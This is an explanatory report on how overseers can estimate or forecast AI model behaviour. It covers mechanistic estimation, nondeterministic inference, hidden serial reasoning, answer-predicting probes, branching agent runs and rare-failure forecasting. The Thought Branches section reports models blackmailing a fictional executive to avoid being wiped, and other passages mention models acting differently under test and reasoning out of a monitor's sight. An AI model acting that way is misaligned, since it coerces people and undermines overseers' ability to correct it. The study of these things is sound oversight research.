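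The user chooses K, the highest order of cumulant to track. In a wide network with n neurons per layer, each extra order divides the mean squared error by about n, but a layer has about n^K cumulants of order K. At width 256, that is 65,536 for the second order and 17 million for the third. Wu and colleagues found a compact way to store the higher orders, which cuts the running time by a factor of about n. They also had to treat separately the cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once, because these are unusually large, and to track one extra total when K is odd. Without these two adjustments, the error stopped shrinking as the network became wider.

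For a network with n neurons per layer and an error tolerance of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², because it needs about 1/ε² runs and each run uses n² weights per layer. Wu and colleagues prove that their method takes time proportional to n/ε², which is a factor of n faster. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a tolerance no larger than about 1/n, and neurons that apply a polynomial. The result is about the average error over random weights as n grows, so it guarantees nothing at any particular width.

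They therefore tested the method on networks of width 256 with ordinary neurons, using the average of 17 billion runs as the correct answer. With two hidden layers, the best versions needed about a thousandth of the arithmetic that sampling needed for the same error. With four, they needed between a tenth and a hundredth, and in some cases less. With eight, they started to do worse than sampling once K reached 4. These figures count arithmetic operations, not running time. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method often takes longer than sampling on a real computer, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise the code.

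### Rare events in random networks

Wu and colleagues also estimated the probability that a neuron's final total would exceed 3, in networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. With K set to 3, their method used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs. Sampling that many runs is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. The mechanistic estimates had a relative error under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower than that threshold, or about one in 570,000. They beat every other method compared until the probability fell to nearly 10,000 times below the threshold, or about one in 57 million.

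The method can do this because it estimates the shape of the whole distribution, including the tail, so the event doesn't have to occur in a sample. However, a large total in a random network is a relatively easy kind of rare event to estimate. A trained network might do something harmful only when its input contains a particular password. This behaviour could depend on many neurons acting together and barely affect the low-order cumulants.

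A good estimate of a rare event's probability could also be used in training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights using sampled examples, which may never include a rare disaster. Wu and colleagues propose adjusting the weights to reduce a mechanistic estimate of the loss instead. They used this method to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. It learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training.

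### From random weights to trained ones

The method relies on random weights, which keep the higher-order cumulants small. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and the method would then need a way to identify which ones to track. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The remaining step is to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, and ARC expects this to be much harder.

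The explanation could describe a more structured random process that could plausibly have produced the trained weights. This amounts to compressing the weights, because a list of numbers with a pattern has a shorter description than one without. But this approach fails, at least in its simple form, if the network computes a one-way function of its weights, one that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. A network could put its weights through such a function and use the results as the weights for everything else it does. Those results could have a strong pattern even if the original weights looked random. ARC suggests compressing the results instead, but then the explanation has to identify which part of the calculation contains the pattern.

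Even tiny trained networks are difficult to understand. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. The largest that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights and failed, and language models have billions. These failures don't count directly against the matching sampling principle, because it doesn't require human understanding.

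Another difficulty is that the prompts people send to a language model don't follow a bell curve or any other known formula. Developers have only a large collection of examples. Winer says ARC still needs a way to deal with such inputs, as well as a precise mathematical definition of good behaviour.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, opened a contest to improve on these methods. Contestants wrote programs that received the weights of a random network and had to estimate the average output of each neuron in its last layer. Each program could use about as much arithmetic as 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. Contestants could use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the organisers wrote that they strongly expected the best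 possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

The warm-up networks had eight layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced an increase to 32 layers at the same width of 256, and total prizes of over $150,000. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

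*A technique census of Phase 1*, an AI-assisted digest that a participant posted in August, reports that methods tracking only means, variances and covariances had about 40 times the squared error of ordinary sampling. Adding third-order cumulants improved accuracy 46-fold in networks with four layers, but only 1.3-fold in networks with 32, where the calculation also became unstable. An attempt to add fourth-order cumulants ran out of memory. One participant found that an error in the estimated means neither shrinks nor grows from one layer to the next, so the new errors from each of the 32 layers accumulate.

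Some of the best documented entries ran the network on a chosen set of inputs. In these networks, doubling an input doubles the output, so a formula can account for the input's length and only its direction matters. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used a fixed set of evenly spread directions, 66,048 of them according to the census. It scored 4.2 times better than a sampling reference, partly because it earned credit for using less than its full budget. The method isn't random, but it still relies on the inputs it tries being representative of the rest, so it isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense.

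According to the census, the leading entries had squared errors roughly a hundred times lower than this one's, and their makers had published nothing about them by mid-August. Those errors were close to the noise in the contest's reference answers, which came from about a billion sampled runs. The documented entries are therefore weak evidence about the best possible method.

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, partly to give cumulant methods a better chance of winning. Submissions closed on October 17, but it isn't yet clear whether the change was enough.

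The Phase 1 result doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, under which a good mechanistic estimator exists but may take people longer than a few weeks to find. The principle even implies that a mechanistic estimator can match the cleverest sampling method, because such a method is itself a program with random inputs. The result does count against the more specific expectation that ARC's existing methods would be easy to extend to deep networks. It's unclear whether anyone at ARC expected this, since the announcement said only that the methods break down as depth grows and that there was plenty of room for improvement.

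### An average with no shortcut

ARC had also hoped to prove that a mechanistic estimator can always do slightly better than sampling. Its researchers measured this by adding up an estimator's squared errors over every possible budget, from one run upwards. For sampling, this total is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit. An estimator with a finite total must improve a little faster than sampling, though the gain need only be logarithmic.

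They found estimators with finite totals for several problems, including the share of assignments that satisfy a random formula like those in 3-SAT. But on December 4, 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to the general claim. They checked it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The counterexample shows that for some averages, no estimator can beat sampling even by this small margin, in an idealised setting that counts only how often an estimator consults a random oracle. Extending the result to ordinary programs may require an unproven assumption about which problems are hard.

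The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that mechanistic estimates do as well as sampling, not better, but Hilton and colleagues regard it as slight evidence against the principle. The greater setback is practical, because they had hoped to replace the vague word "mechanistic" with a measurable advantage over sampling, so that AI systems could search for good estimators without judging what counts as one. That test was already imperfect, since methods that aren't mechanistic often have the same advantage. ARC had spent about a person-year on the conjecture, and Hilton and colleagues now think it was a mistake to put so much effort into a formal problem that AI systems could probably soon solve.

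## Repeating one run of a language model

An overseer who is interested in one particular reply from a language model, rather than an average, can run a second copy of the model on the same prompt, given its weights and as much computing power as its operator has. This always works in principle, though repeating a run exactly takes more care than one might expect. Whether there is a quicker method depends on what the overseer wants to know about the reply.

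### One token at a time

To pick the next token, the program around a language model can lay the model's probabilities for all possible tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draw a random number, and take the token whose stretch of the line contains it. At a setting called temperature 0, it skips the draw and takes the most probable token. It then adds the token to the text and runs the model again. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write this as

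f^(k+1)(x) = f^k(x) · f(f^k(x)),

where x is the prompt, f is the function that gives the next token, f^k(x) is the text after k new tokens, and the dot means joining the new token to the end. Like the Collatz program, a language model applies one fixed rule over and over to its own result.

By a common estimate, a language model does two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition, for each weight it uses. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model whose weights anyone can download, has 235 billion weights but uses only about 22 billion of them for any one token. A token therefore takes about 44 billion operations, and a reply of 1,000 tokens about 44 trillion. This estimate leaves out some of the work of attention, the part of a transformer that draws on earlier tokens, and that work grows with the length of the text. Thousands of processors can share the work on a single token, but the model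 has to generate the tokens one after another. At 50 tokens a second, the reply takes 20 seconds.

A language model processes a prompt faster than it writes a reply of the same length, because all the prompt's tokens are known at the start and the model can work on them in parallel in one pass. It can process a finished reply the same way, so an overseer who has the reply and its random draws can confirm in one pass that the model would have picked each token. This check takes about as much arithmetic as writing the reply but much less time, so checking is faster than predicting, as it is for repeated squaring.

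### Reading the output first

If the second copy gets the same prompt and the same random draws, it should produce the same reply with the same amount of computation. When both copies start together on equal hardware, they also finish together, so the overseer gets no advance notice. But the overseer doesn't need advance notice if the operator holds back each reply until the overseer approves it, as in the filter Melo and colleagues proposed. The overseer then needs a second copy only to check that the operator handed over the real output or to reconstruct a run after an accident.

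An agent's run is harder to repeat, because its later prompts include the results of its earlier actions, such as the contents of a web page or an error message. Anyone who repeats the run needs a record of all those results. To prevent harm, the overseer also has to approve each action before it happens. If the agent is about to run a 500-line program it has just written, the overseer can see the code but still has to work out what it will do.

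### Identical requests, different replies

Sending the same prompt to a commercial language model twice can produce two different replies, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces this to rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits. With three digits, the sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is stored as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because of this rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1.

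Even with random sampling turned off, a language model can give different replies to the same prompt, mainly because a server handles many people's requests together in a batch. Its software splits up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are, so one person's reply depends slightly on how busy the server is. Engineers often attributed the differences to the graphics chips on which models run, since many processors share each sum and might finish in a different order each time. But Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip and got the same result to the last digit.

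The lab sent Qwen3-235B-A22B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

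Most rounding differences have no visible effect because they change probabilities only very slightly. They can change which token is chosen when two tokens are almost tied for most probable or, if the program draws random numbers, when a draw lands very close to the border between two tokens. Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, so everything after it can differ too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025) finds that the problem is especially pronounced in models that reason at length before answering, and that the number and version of the graphics chips can also change the replies.

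The remedy is to add the numbers in a fixed order regardless of the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 short replies from 26 seconds to 42, although the lab hadn't tried very hard to optimise its software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, adopted the method. The fix deals only with batches, so an overseer may still need the same type of chip and the same software version as the operator.

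Exact repetition matters less if someone has saved the text. Investigators can feed the recorded tokens to their own copy of the model instead of letting it generate new ones. Rounding differences then can't change the text, and the numbers inside the model nearly match those from the original run.

### How much one pass can do

Repeating the run on a second copy of the model takes as long as the original run. To find out whether a faster method is possible, theorists have asked how much of the work must be done in sequence.

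Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, studied a single pass through a transformer, which produces one token. The number of layers is fixed when the model is built. A longer text gives each layer more work, but each layer does this work in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the numbers inside the model have only about log n digits for a text of n tokens, any problem such a pass can solve belongs to a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with a number of gates bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. The gates can count, so one gate might output 1 if at least 50 of its 100 inputs are 1.

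TC⁰ seems to exclude some simple tasks. Suppose five cups stand in a row, each instruction moves three of them round in a cycle, and the task is to work out where each cup is after n instructions. A person can do this in n steps by writing down the new arrangement after each instruction. A faster, parallel method combines neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, so that a thousand instructions take ten rounds. The number of rounds grows with log n, which puts the problem in NC¹, a class where circuits may become deeper as the input grows, but only in proportion to log n. It is one of the hardest problems in that class. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no transformer can solve it in a single pass for every length of input.

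Most current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The model takes each token it writes back in as input and runs another full pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much this adds to what a model can compute for an input of n tokens.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
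| About log n | Only problems that need about log n squares of memory |
| About n | At least everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The results in the last two rows assume a slightly idealised transformer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) covers the more realistic case in which the model's numbers have a fixed number of digits. In that case too, writing out intermediate steps lets a model with few layers solve problems that would otherwise need many layers.

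We can conclude that tracking the cups requires the written steps only if we assume that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. The weaker assumption that TC⁰ ≠ P is enough to conclude that some problem in P requires them. Both assumptions seem very likely, but nobody has proved either. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an overview from August 2026, describes the larger classes only as "believed to be significantly more powerful". The results from that autumn in *OpenAI Math Collection* and in Aaronson's post do not include a proof that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

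Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that the limits apply only to long enough inputs, which matters a lot for problems like the cups. If a model with 60 layers used three of them for each round of combining, it could do 20 rounds, enough for a million instructions. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a large model solving any puzzle of this kind that a user is likely to type in, though training might not find the right weights.

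### Testing models without their reasoning

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with puzzles like the one about the cups. The researchers trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on puzzles with 8 to 128 instructions. Models that wrote a running result after each instruction solved puzzles of every length. When the researchers deleted those results before the model answered, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which is 1 in 60 for five cups. Models trained to answer immediately did well on short puzzles but failed on longer ones, and models with more layers handled longer puzzles before failing.

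The paper also proves that, however the model was trained, replacing the chain with anything that ignores its content, such as filler tokens, leaves the model no better than the best fixed-depth circuit. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, that circuit can only guess the answer for the cups. Nobody knows how well it could do on ordinary mathematics questions.

He and colleagues still tried such questions on openly available models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Erasing the chain lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of competition problems. Shuffling its sentences didn't lower accuracy, since the answer was usually still readable, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain did. These experiments show that the tested models depend on their written reasoning, but don't rule out that some network could answer the same questions in one pass.

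Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, instead estimated how many steps a real model can take in sequence between one written token and the next. They allowed each elementary step to combine at most two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two rounds. Take a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

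- The first layer multiplies by a weight and turns negative results into 0, which takes 2 steps.
- The second multiplies, adds in two rounds and turns negative totals into 0, which takes 4.
- The output multiplies and adds in two rounds, which takes 3.

The depth is at most 9. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the same kind of count gives 11,322 + 20·log₂T steps for a text of T tokens, or 11,662 at the maximum length. Doubling the text adds only 20 steps, but each token the model writes allows up to 11,662 more, so the total can exceed 11 million after 1,000 tokens.

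These figures are upper limits, because a cleverer arrangement of the same calculation might need fewer steps. They are also fairly high. A great deal of reasoning might fit into 11,662 steps, so an overseer can't conclude from the count alone that nothing important happens out of sight. The count is more useful for comparing designs. Some experimental models feed their internal numbers back in without writing a token, and *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews evidence that this can extend a model's abilities as written steps do. But an overseer may then have nothing to read. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) recommends that companies track this count, because models with more room for hidden reasoning are expected to be harder to monitor, though this has not yet been measured.

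### Is there a shortcut to the reply?

None of this proves that a language model's run has no shortcut, but Merrill and Sabharwal's result about P does imply that some runs have no very large shortcut. In their construction, a transformer imitates t steps of a Turing machine in t tokens. The tokens record what the machine did, and the transformer looks back through them to find what the machine last wrote on each square. Such a transformer can imitate a universal machine, so by the time hierarchy theorem no method can predict all of its runs in far fewer than t steps. The theorem doesn't rule out a method much faster than ordinary simulation of the transformer, which takes up to about t² steps. Whether a parallel computer could reach the end in far fewer rounds than there are tokens is, in general, the question of P versus NC again.

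That transformer has weights chosen by hand. A person who knows what a model is doing can sometimes get the result with very little computation. Suppose a user asks Qwen3-235B-A22B to write out the Collatz run from 27. At ten tokens a step, the 111 steps take the model about 49 trillion operations, while a pocket calculator needs a few hundred. The calculator's result correctly predicts the model's answer only if the model makes no mistakes, which is a reasonable assumption for a task this easy.

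### Guessing several tokens ahead

There is also a general way to speed up generation, because much of a reply is easy to guess. For example, a small model could probably guess that "in" comes after "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918,". Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, had a small model guess the next few tokens and the large model check them all in one pass. The check takes little longer than producing one token, because much of the time for a single token is spent moving the weights from memory to the processors.

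For each guessed token x, let q(x) be the probability that the small model gave it and p(x) the large model's probability. The program goes through the guesses in order:

1. If p(x) is at least q(x), it keeps the guess.
2. If p(x) is smaller, it keeps the guess with probability p(x)/q(x).
3. If it rejects a guess, it also discards all later ones. It draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gave more probability than the small one did, in proportion to the difference.

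Suppose only two tokens are possible, A and B. The small model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the large model gives each 0.5. The small model guesses A 80% of the time, and the program keeps that guess with probability 0.5/0.8, so A comes out 50% of the time. The small model guesses B the other 20% of the time, and the program always keeps that guess. In the remaining 30% of cases, the program rejects A and replaces it with B, so B also comes out 50% of the time. The method reproduces the large model's probabilities exactly however bad the small model is, although a worse small model leads to more rejections.

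In this example the program keeps 70% of guesses. If that rate held throughout and the small model guessed four tokens at a time, each pass of the large model would yield about 2.8 tokens on average. That count includes one token from the large model itself, which either replaces the first rejected guess or follows four accepted ones. Leviathan and colleagues measured a speed-up of two to three times on T5-XXL, a Google model. *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) compares six methods of this general kind on a model with 33 billion weights. The fastest, EAGLE, was 2.81 times as fast as ordinary generation in one test and 2.14 times as fast in another. Some of the newer work that *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) cites uses diffusion models, which can draft a whole block of tokens at once.

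Speculative decoding saves time but not computation, since the large model still processes every token and the work spent on rejected guesses is wasted. Like Angeltveit's tables for the Collatz program, it speeds up the run by a constant factor. It preserves the probabilities of the possible replies, but it may not give the same reply that the large model alone would have produced from a given set of random draws. An overseer who has the original draws and wants that exact reply can use a simpler rule and keep a guess only if it matches the token that the large model picks with the same draw.

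An overseer who relied on the small model alone would need very little compute to get a forecast, but it would soon diverge from the actual reply. If each guess has a 70% chance of being accepted, the chance that fifty in a row are accepted is about 1 in 56 million. The small model might still get the gist of the reply right, which is often all an overseer wants.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

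A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before giving a one-word answer. Several research groups have tried to predict that answer from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it runs. They use probes, small programs trained on finished runs.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a simple probe to predict a model's answers to yes-or-no questions. It takes the activations at the last token before the reasoning begins and averages them separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". Subtracting the "no" average from the "yes" average gives a direction. If the activations for a new question point in that direction, the model will probably answer "yes". This prediction takes one pass over the prompt and a little arithmetic.

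*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a model will call an outside tool, which is closer to what an overseer would want to know. The paper tests two models on two sets of tasks. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes were right more than 90% of the time in all four cases, and more than 95% of the time in three of them. Oddly, they became less accurate while the model was reasoning. The researchers also altered the activations along the direction they had found, and this influenced whether the model called the tool, so the signal seems to be part of the cause.

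A language model's answer can be predicted earlier when the question is easier. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probes were accurate almost from the start. For 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 replies, the probe was at least 90% confident before the reasoning began and stayed so until the end. In one reply, to a question about what people meant by "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, but the probe's prediction never changed. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes began near chance and improved only as the reasoning went on.

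Larger models' answers were predictable sooner. On the recall questions, the probe for a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion weights started near chance and became accurate mainly in the second half of the reasoning.

The probes can also save computation by stopping the reasoning once their predictions reach high confidence. For DeepSeek-R1, this kept 97% of the original accuracy while saving 68% of the tokens on the recall questions and 50% on the science questions. The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30%, respectively. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that answers often settle in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) shows similar sudden jumps in what a probe can predict. Afzal and colleagues reported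 in 2025 that, before a chain of thought is complete, activations already contain information about whether it will succeed.

These shortcuts are real, and they don't conflict with the theory. A model can often answer a recall question in one pass, so a probe can find the answer before the reasoning starts. A probe can find much less when the answer depends on steps the model hasn't yet taken. This is a problem for overseers, who probably most want early warning of long, complicated plans.

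The accuracy figures also look less impressive for rare events. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 ends in a harmful action, and a probe is right 95% of the time about both harmful and harmless runs. In 100,000 runs it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones but raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct. Such a probe could still help choose which runs to hold back for review, but it couldn't replace reading the output. Because a probe learns from past runs, it may also fail on a prompt unlike any in those runs.

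Repeating the run has no such error rate, at least when rounding is controlled. Repeating a 1,000-token reply from Qwen3-235B-A22B takes another 44 trillion operations and shows what the model does with one prompt and one set of random draws. If a user changes a word of the prompt, the overseer has to run the model again.

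## The many possible runs of an AI agent

An AI agent can go about the same task in many ways. If it has two plausible options at each of 50 turns, there are 2^50 possible runs, or about 10^15. Running them one after another, at a minute each, would take about two billion years. An overseer can observe a thousand runs, but how much they can infer about the rest depends on how much the runs differ and whether dangerous ones are common enough to appear in the sample.

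### Where runs split

Runs of the same agent on the same task can differ because of the random draws used in sampling tokens, which an overseer with a copy of the model can hold constant. They can also differ because of what the model reads along the way, such as users' replies, search results and files that someone else has changed. The overseer has no copy of the users or the internet. As *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out, different replies from tools can make runs diverge even if the model always picks the most probable token.

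Runs on the same task often diverge early. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two attempts by the model Qwen3-32B to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Both used temperature 0, but their reasoning diverged after 93 identical tokens. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compares ten runs of each of 100 tasks for four models. By the second step, runs had diverged on 50.5% of the tasks for Llama, but on only 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Tasks that took more steps led to more distinct sequences of actions.

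Runs that split don't quickly come back together, at least on websites. In an experiment in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed a web agent's chosen first action from its list of options and ran the agent again. The old and new runs chose the same action in only 28% of cases after one step, 22% after two and 27% after three.

### The branching factor

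Counting two options per turn overstates the variety if one of them is much more likely. The branching factor corrects for this. It is e raised to the average entropy per step, where the entropy of a choice is the sum of −p ln p over the probabilities p of its options. Two equally likely options give a branching factor of 2. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.325 and the branching factor is 1.384. Fifty such choices are equivalent to about 11 million equally likely runs, compared with about 10^15 if both options were equally likely each time.

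*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) estimated the branching factor of several families of language models, mainly Llama-2 and Llama-3, from 50 sampled replies per prompt. It compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with aligned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and give the kinds of replies people prefer. The base models' branching factor was typically two to five times higher. The gap could be larger at the start of a reply, where a base model could have a branching factor of 12 and its aligned version 1.2.

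In one set of models that wrote stories, training on example replies lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and training on people's preferences lowered it to 2.17. Yang and colleagues suspect such training mostly steers a model onto narrow paths the base model already had. When a small aligned model supplied occasional words in a base model's reply, the base model's branching factor also fell.

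The branching factor usually also fell as a reply went on, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. A model apparently becomes more predictable as it reads more of its own text. When random tokens replaced the start of the text, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. A small test with an agent's plan showed a similar jump. The model had more plausible next steps after a message that part of the plan had failed than after a message that all was going as expected, though the effect was smaller for heavily aligned models. So an agent may be least predictable just after something surprising happens, which is when an overseer would most like to know what it will do.

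Even a low branching factor leaves a vast number of runs. At a constant 1.2, a reply of 1,000 tokens has about 10^79 effective versions, close to the number of atoms in the observable universe. The measure also barely reflects rare behaviour. At each token, Yang and colleagues left out the least likely options, which made up to 10% of the probability. Even if they had kept every option, one with a one-in-a-million chance would raise the branching factor by less than 0.002%, so a model with a branching factor near 1 could still do something disastrous once in a million replies.

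### Tokens that change the outcome

Most of those 10^79 versions differ only in wording. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for the few tokens that change a reply's final answer. They had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, answer 30 questions from each of seven sets, always picking the most probable token. Then, at every position in each answer, they generated 30 new continuations from each alternative token with a probability of at least 5% and recorded the final answers.

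One question required identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. The model then wrote "Mia", after which nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. In a mathematics problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote a different word, although the text in the bracket was irrelevant to the answer.

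The share of answers with at least one abrupt change of this kind was 63% when the model had to join the last letters of four names, 43% on a broad test of knowledge, 7% for short stories and 0% for a puzzle about flipping coins. These figures count only changes along the path the model took. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance that random sampling would get through a whole answer without picking a token that leads to a very different outcome. The average chance was between 13% and 33% in every set of questions, and only 20% even for the coin puzzle.

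Finding these forks took about a million tokens, or about $2, per answer. *Forking Fast* (2026) describes a way to find them from fewer samples. With few samples, an apparent fork may be only noise, so the method relies on the pattern that Bigelow and colleagues had seen, in which the likely outcome hardly changes for long stretches and then jumps suddenly.

Forks often can't be found just by picking out the tokens about which the model was least certain, though this would take less computation. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) shows why. A model may give "company" and "company's" similar probabilities when either choice leads to the same answer. To learn whether a choice mattered, the researchers still had to continue the text from both options.

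### Resampling a model's reasoning

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to whole sentences of a model's reasoning. In its fictional scenario, an AI assistant reads in company emails that the chief technology officer is about to wipe it, and that he is having an affair. Models given this scenario sometimes blackmail him. For each of four models, the researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail, then generated 100 new continuations from every sentence. A piece of reasoning with 50 sentences therefore produced 5,000 continuations.

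Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" appeared in some of the reasoning and had little effect on the final decision, though a reader would naturally take them to be the cause of the blackmail. When the researchers resampled from that point, the idea usually disappeared after one to four attempts. The measured effect of its absence was about as large as a change in the chance of blackmail from 50% to 53%. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and had more influence.

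Macar and colleagues call this a null finding from one scenario. It doesn't prove that the models had no drive to preserve themselves, since such a drive might not appear in the text. Still, it is a good reason not to explain a model's behaviour from a single run.

An overseer can't explore the branches by writing them, either. Sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern had little effect on the models' decisions when the researchers wrote them or copied them from other reasoning. Sentences with the same meaning had much larger effects when the model itself had produced them at that point in its reasoning, and some eliminated blackmail entirely.

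Some outcomes build up gradually instead of depending on a sudden fork. In another experiment, the researchers added a misleading hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer B. They took reasoning that had ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, removed the hint from the question, and had the model continue from various points in that reasoning. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sharp jump at any one sentence. Checking only for forks would miss a gradual bias like this.

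Macar and colleagues say that their method currently takes too much computation for real-time monitoring. It suits an investigation after an incident, when the overseer has one recorded run and wants to know how easily it could have gone differently.

### What a million clean tests show

Suppose an agent has passed N tests without a failure. If its failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all N is (1 − p)^N. This chance is 5% when N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/N. A higher failure rate would produce at least one failure in N tests more than 95% of the time.

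After a million clean tests, the failure rate could still be three in a million, which would mean 3,000 failures over a billion uses. The true number may well be zero, but lowering the upper limit to one expected failure in a billion uses would take three billion clean tests.

This calculation assumes that the tests resemble actual use. It doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for the worst possible prompt, or to a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. A mechanistic estimate from the weights might avoid so many runs, but nobody can yet make one for a large trained model.

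### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Counting failures doesn't show how likely each prompt was to cause one. Two prompts may both get a harmless reply even though one had a 1% chance of getting a harmful one and the other had practically none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast failures that no test has yet produced. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, studied prompts that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they chose one specific harmful answer per substance and calculated its probability from the model's token probabilities, instead of sampling replies until it appeared.

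The riskiest prompt in a large collection is usually riskier than the riskiest in a small one, and Jones and colleagues found that this growth tends to follow a regular pattern. Suppose that out of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have at least a 10^-8 chance of getting the harmful answer, and the top 0.1% have at least a 10^-4 chance. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4, for a tenfold step towards the extreme. If it keeps halving, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts should have about a 1% chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 about a 10% chance. The method fits a line of this kind to the ten riskiest prompts in a test set and extends it. (The straight line appears if −ln(−ln p) is plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Statisticians have shown that the extremes of many distributions behave in this way.)

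Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts against larger sets of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten of the right answer. Over all combinations of sizes and models, the figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. For an overseer, underestimating the risk is usually worse than overestimating it. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

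These forecasts are impressive given how little data they use, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for deciding whether to release a model. They also depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to be the riskiest. The larger sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the test sets, while a popular model handles billions of requests. The prompts in the larger sets and the test sets came from the same source, so the line may no longer apply if attackers learn from their failures or people start to use the model for something new.

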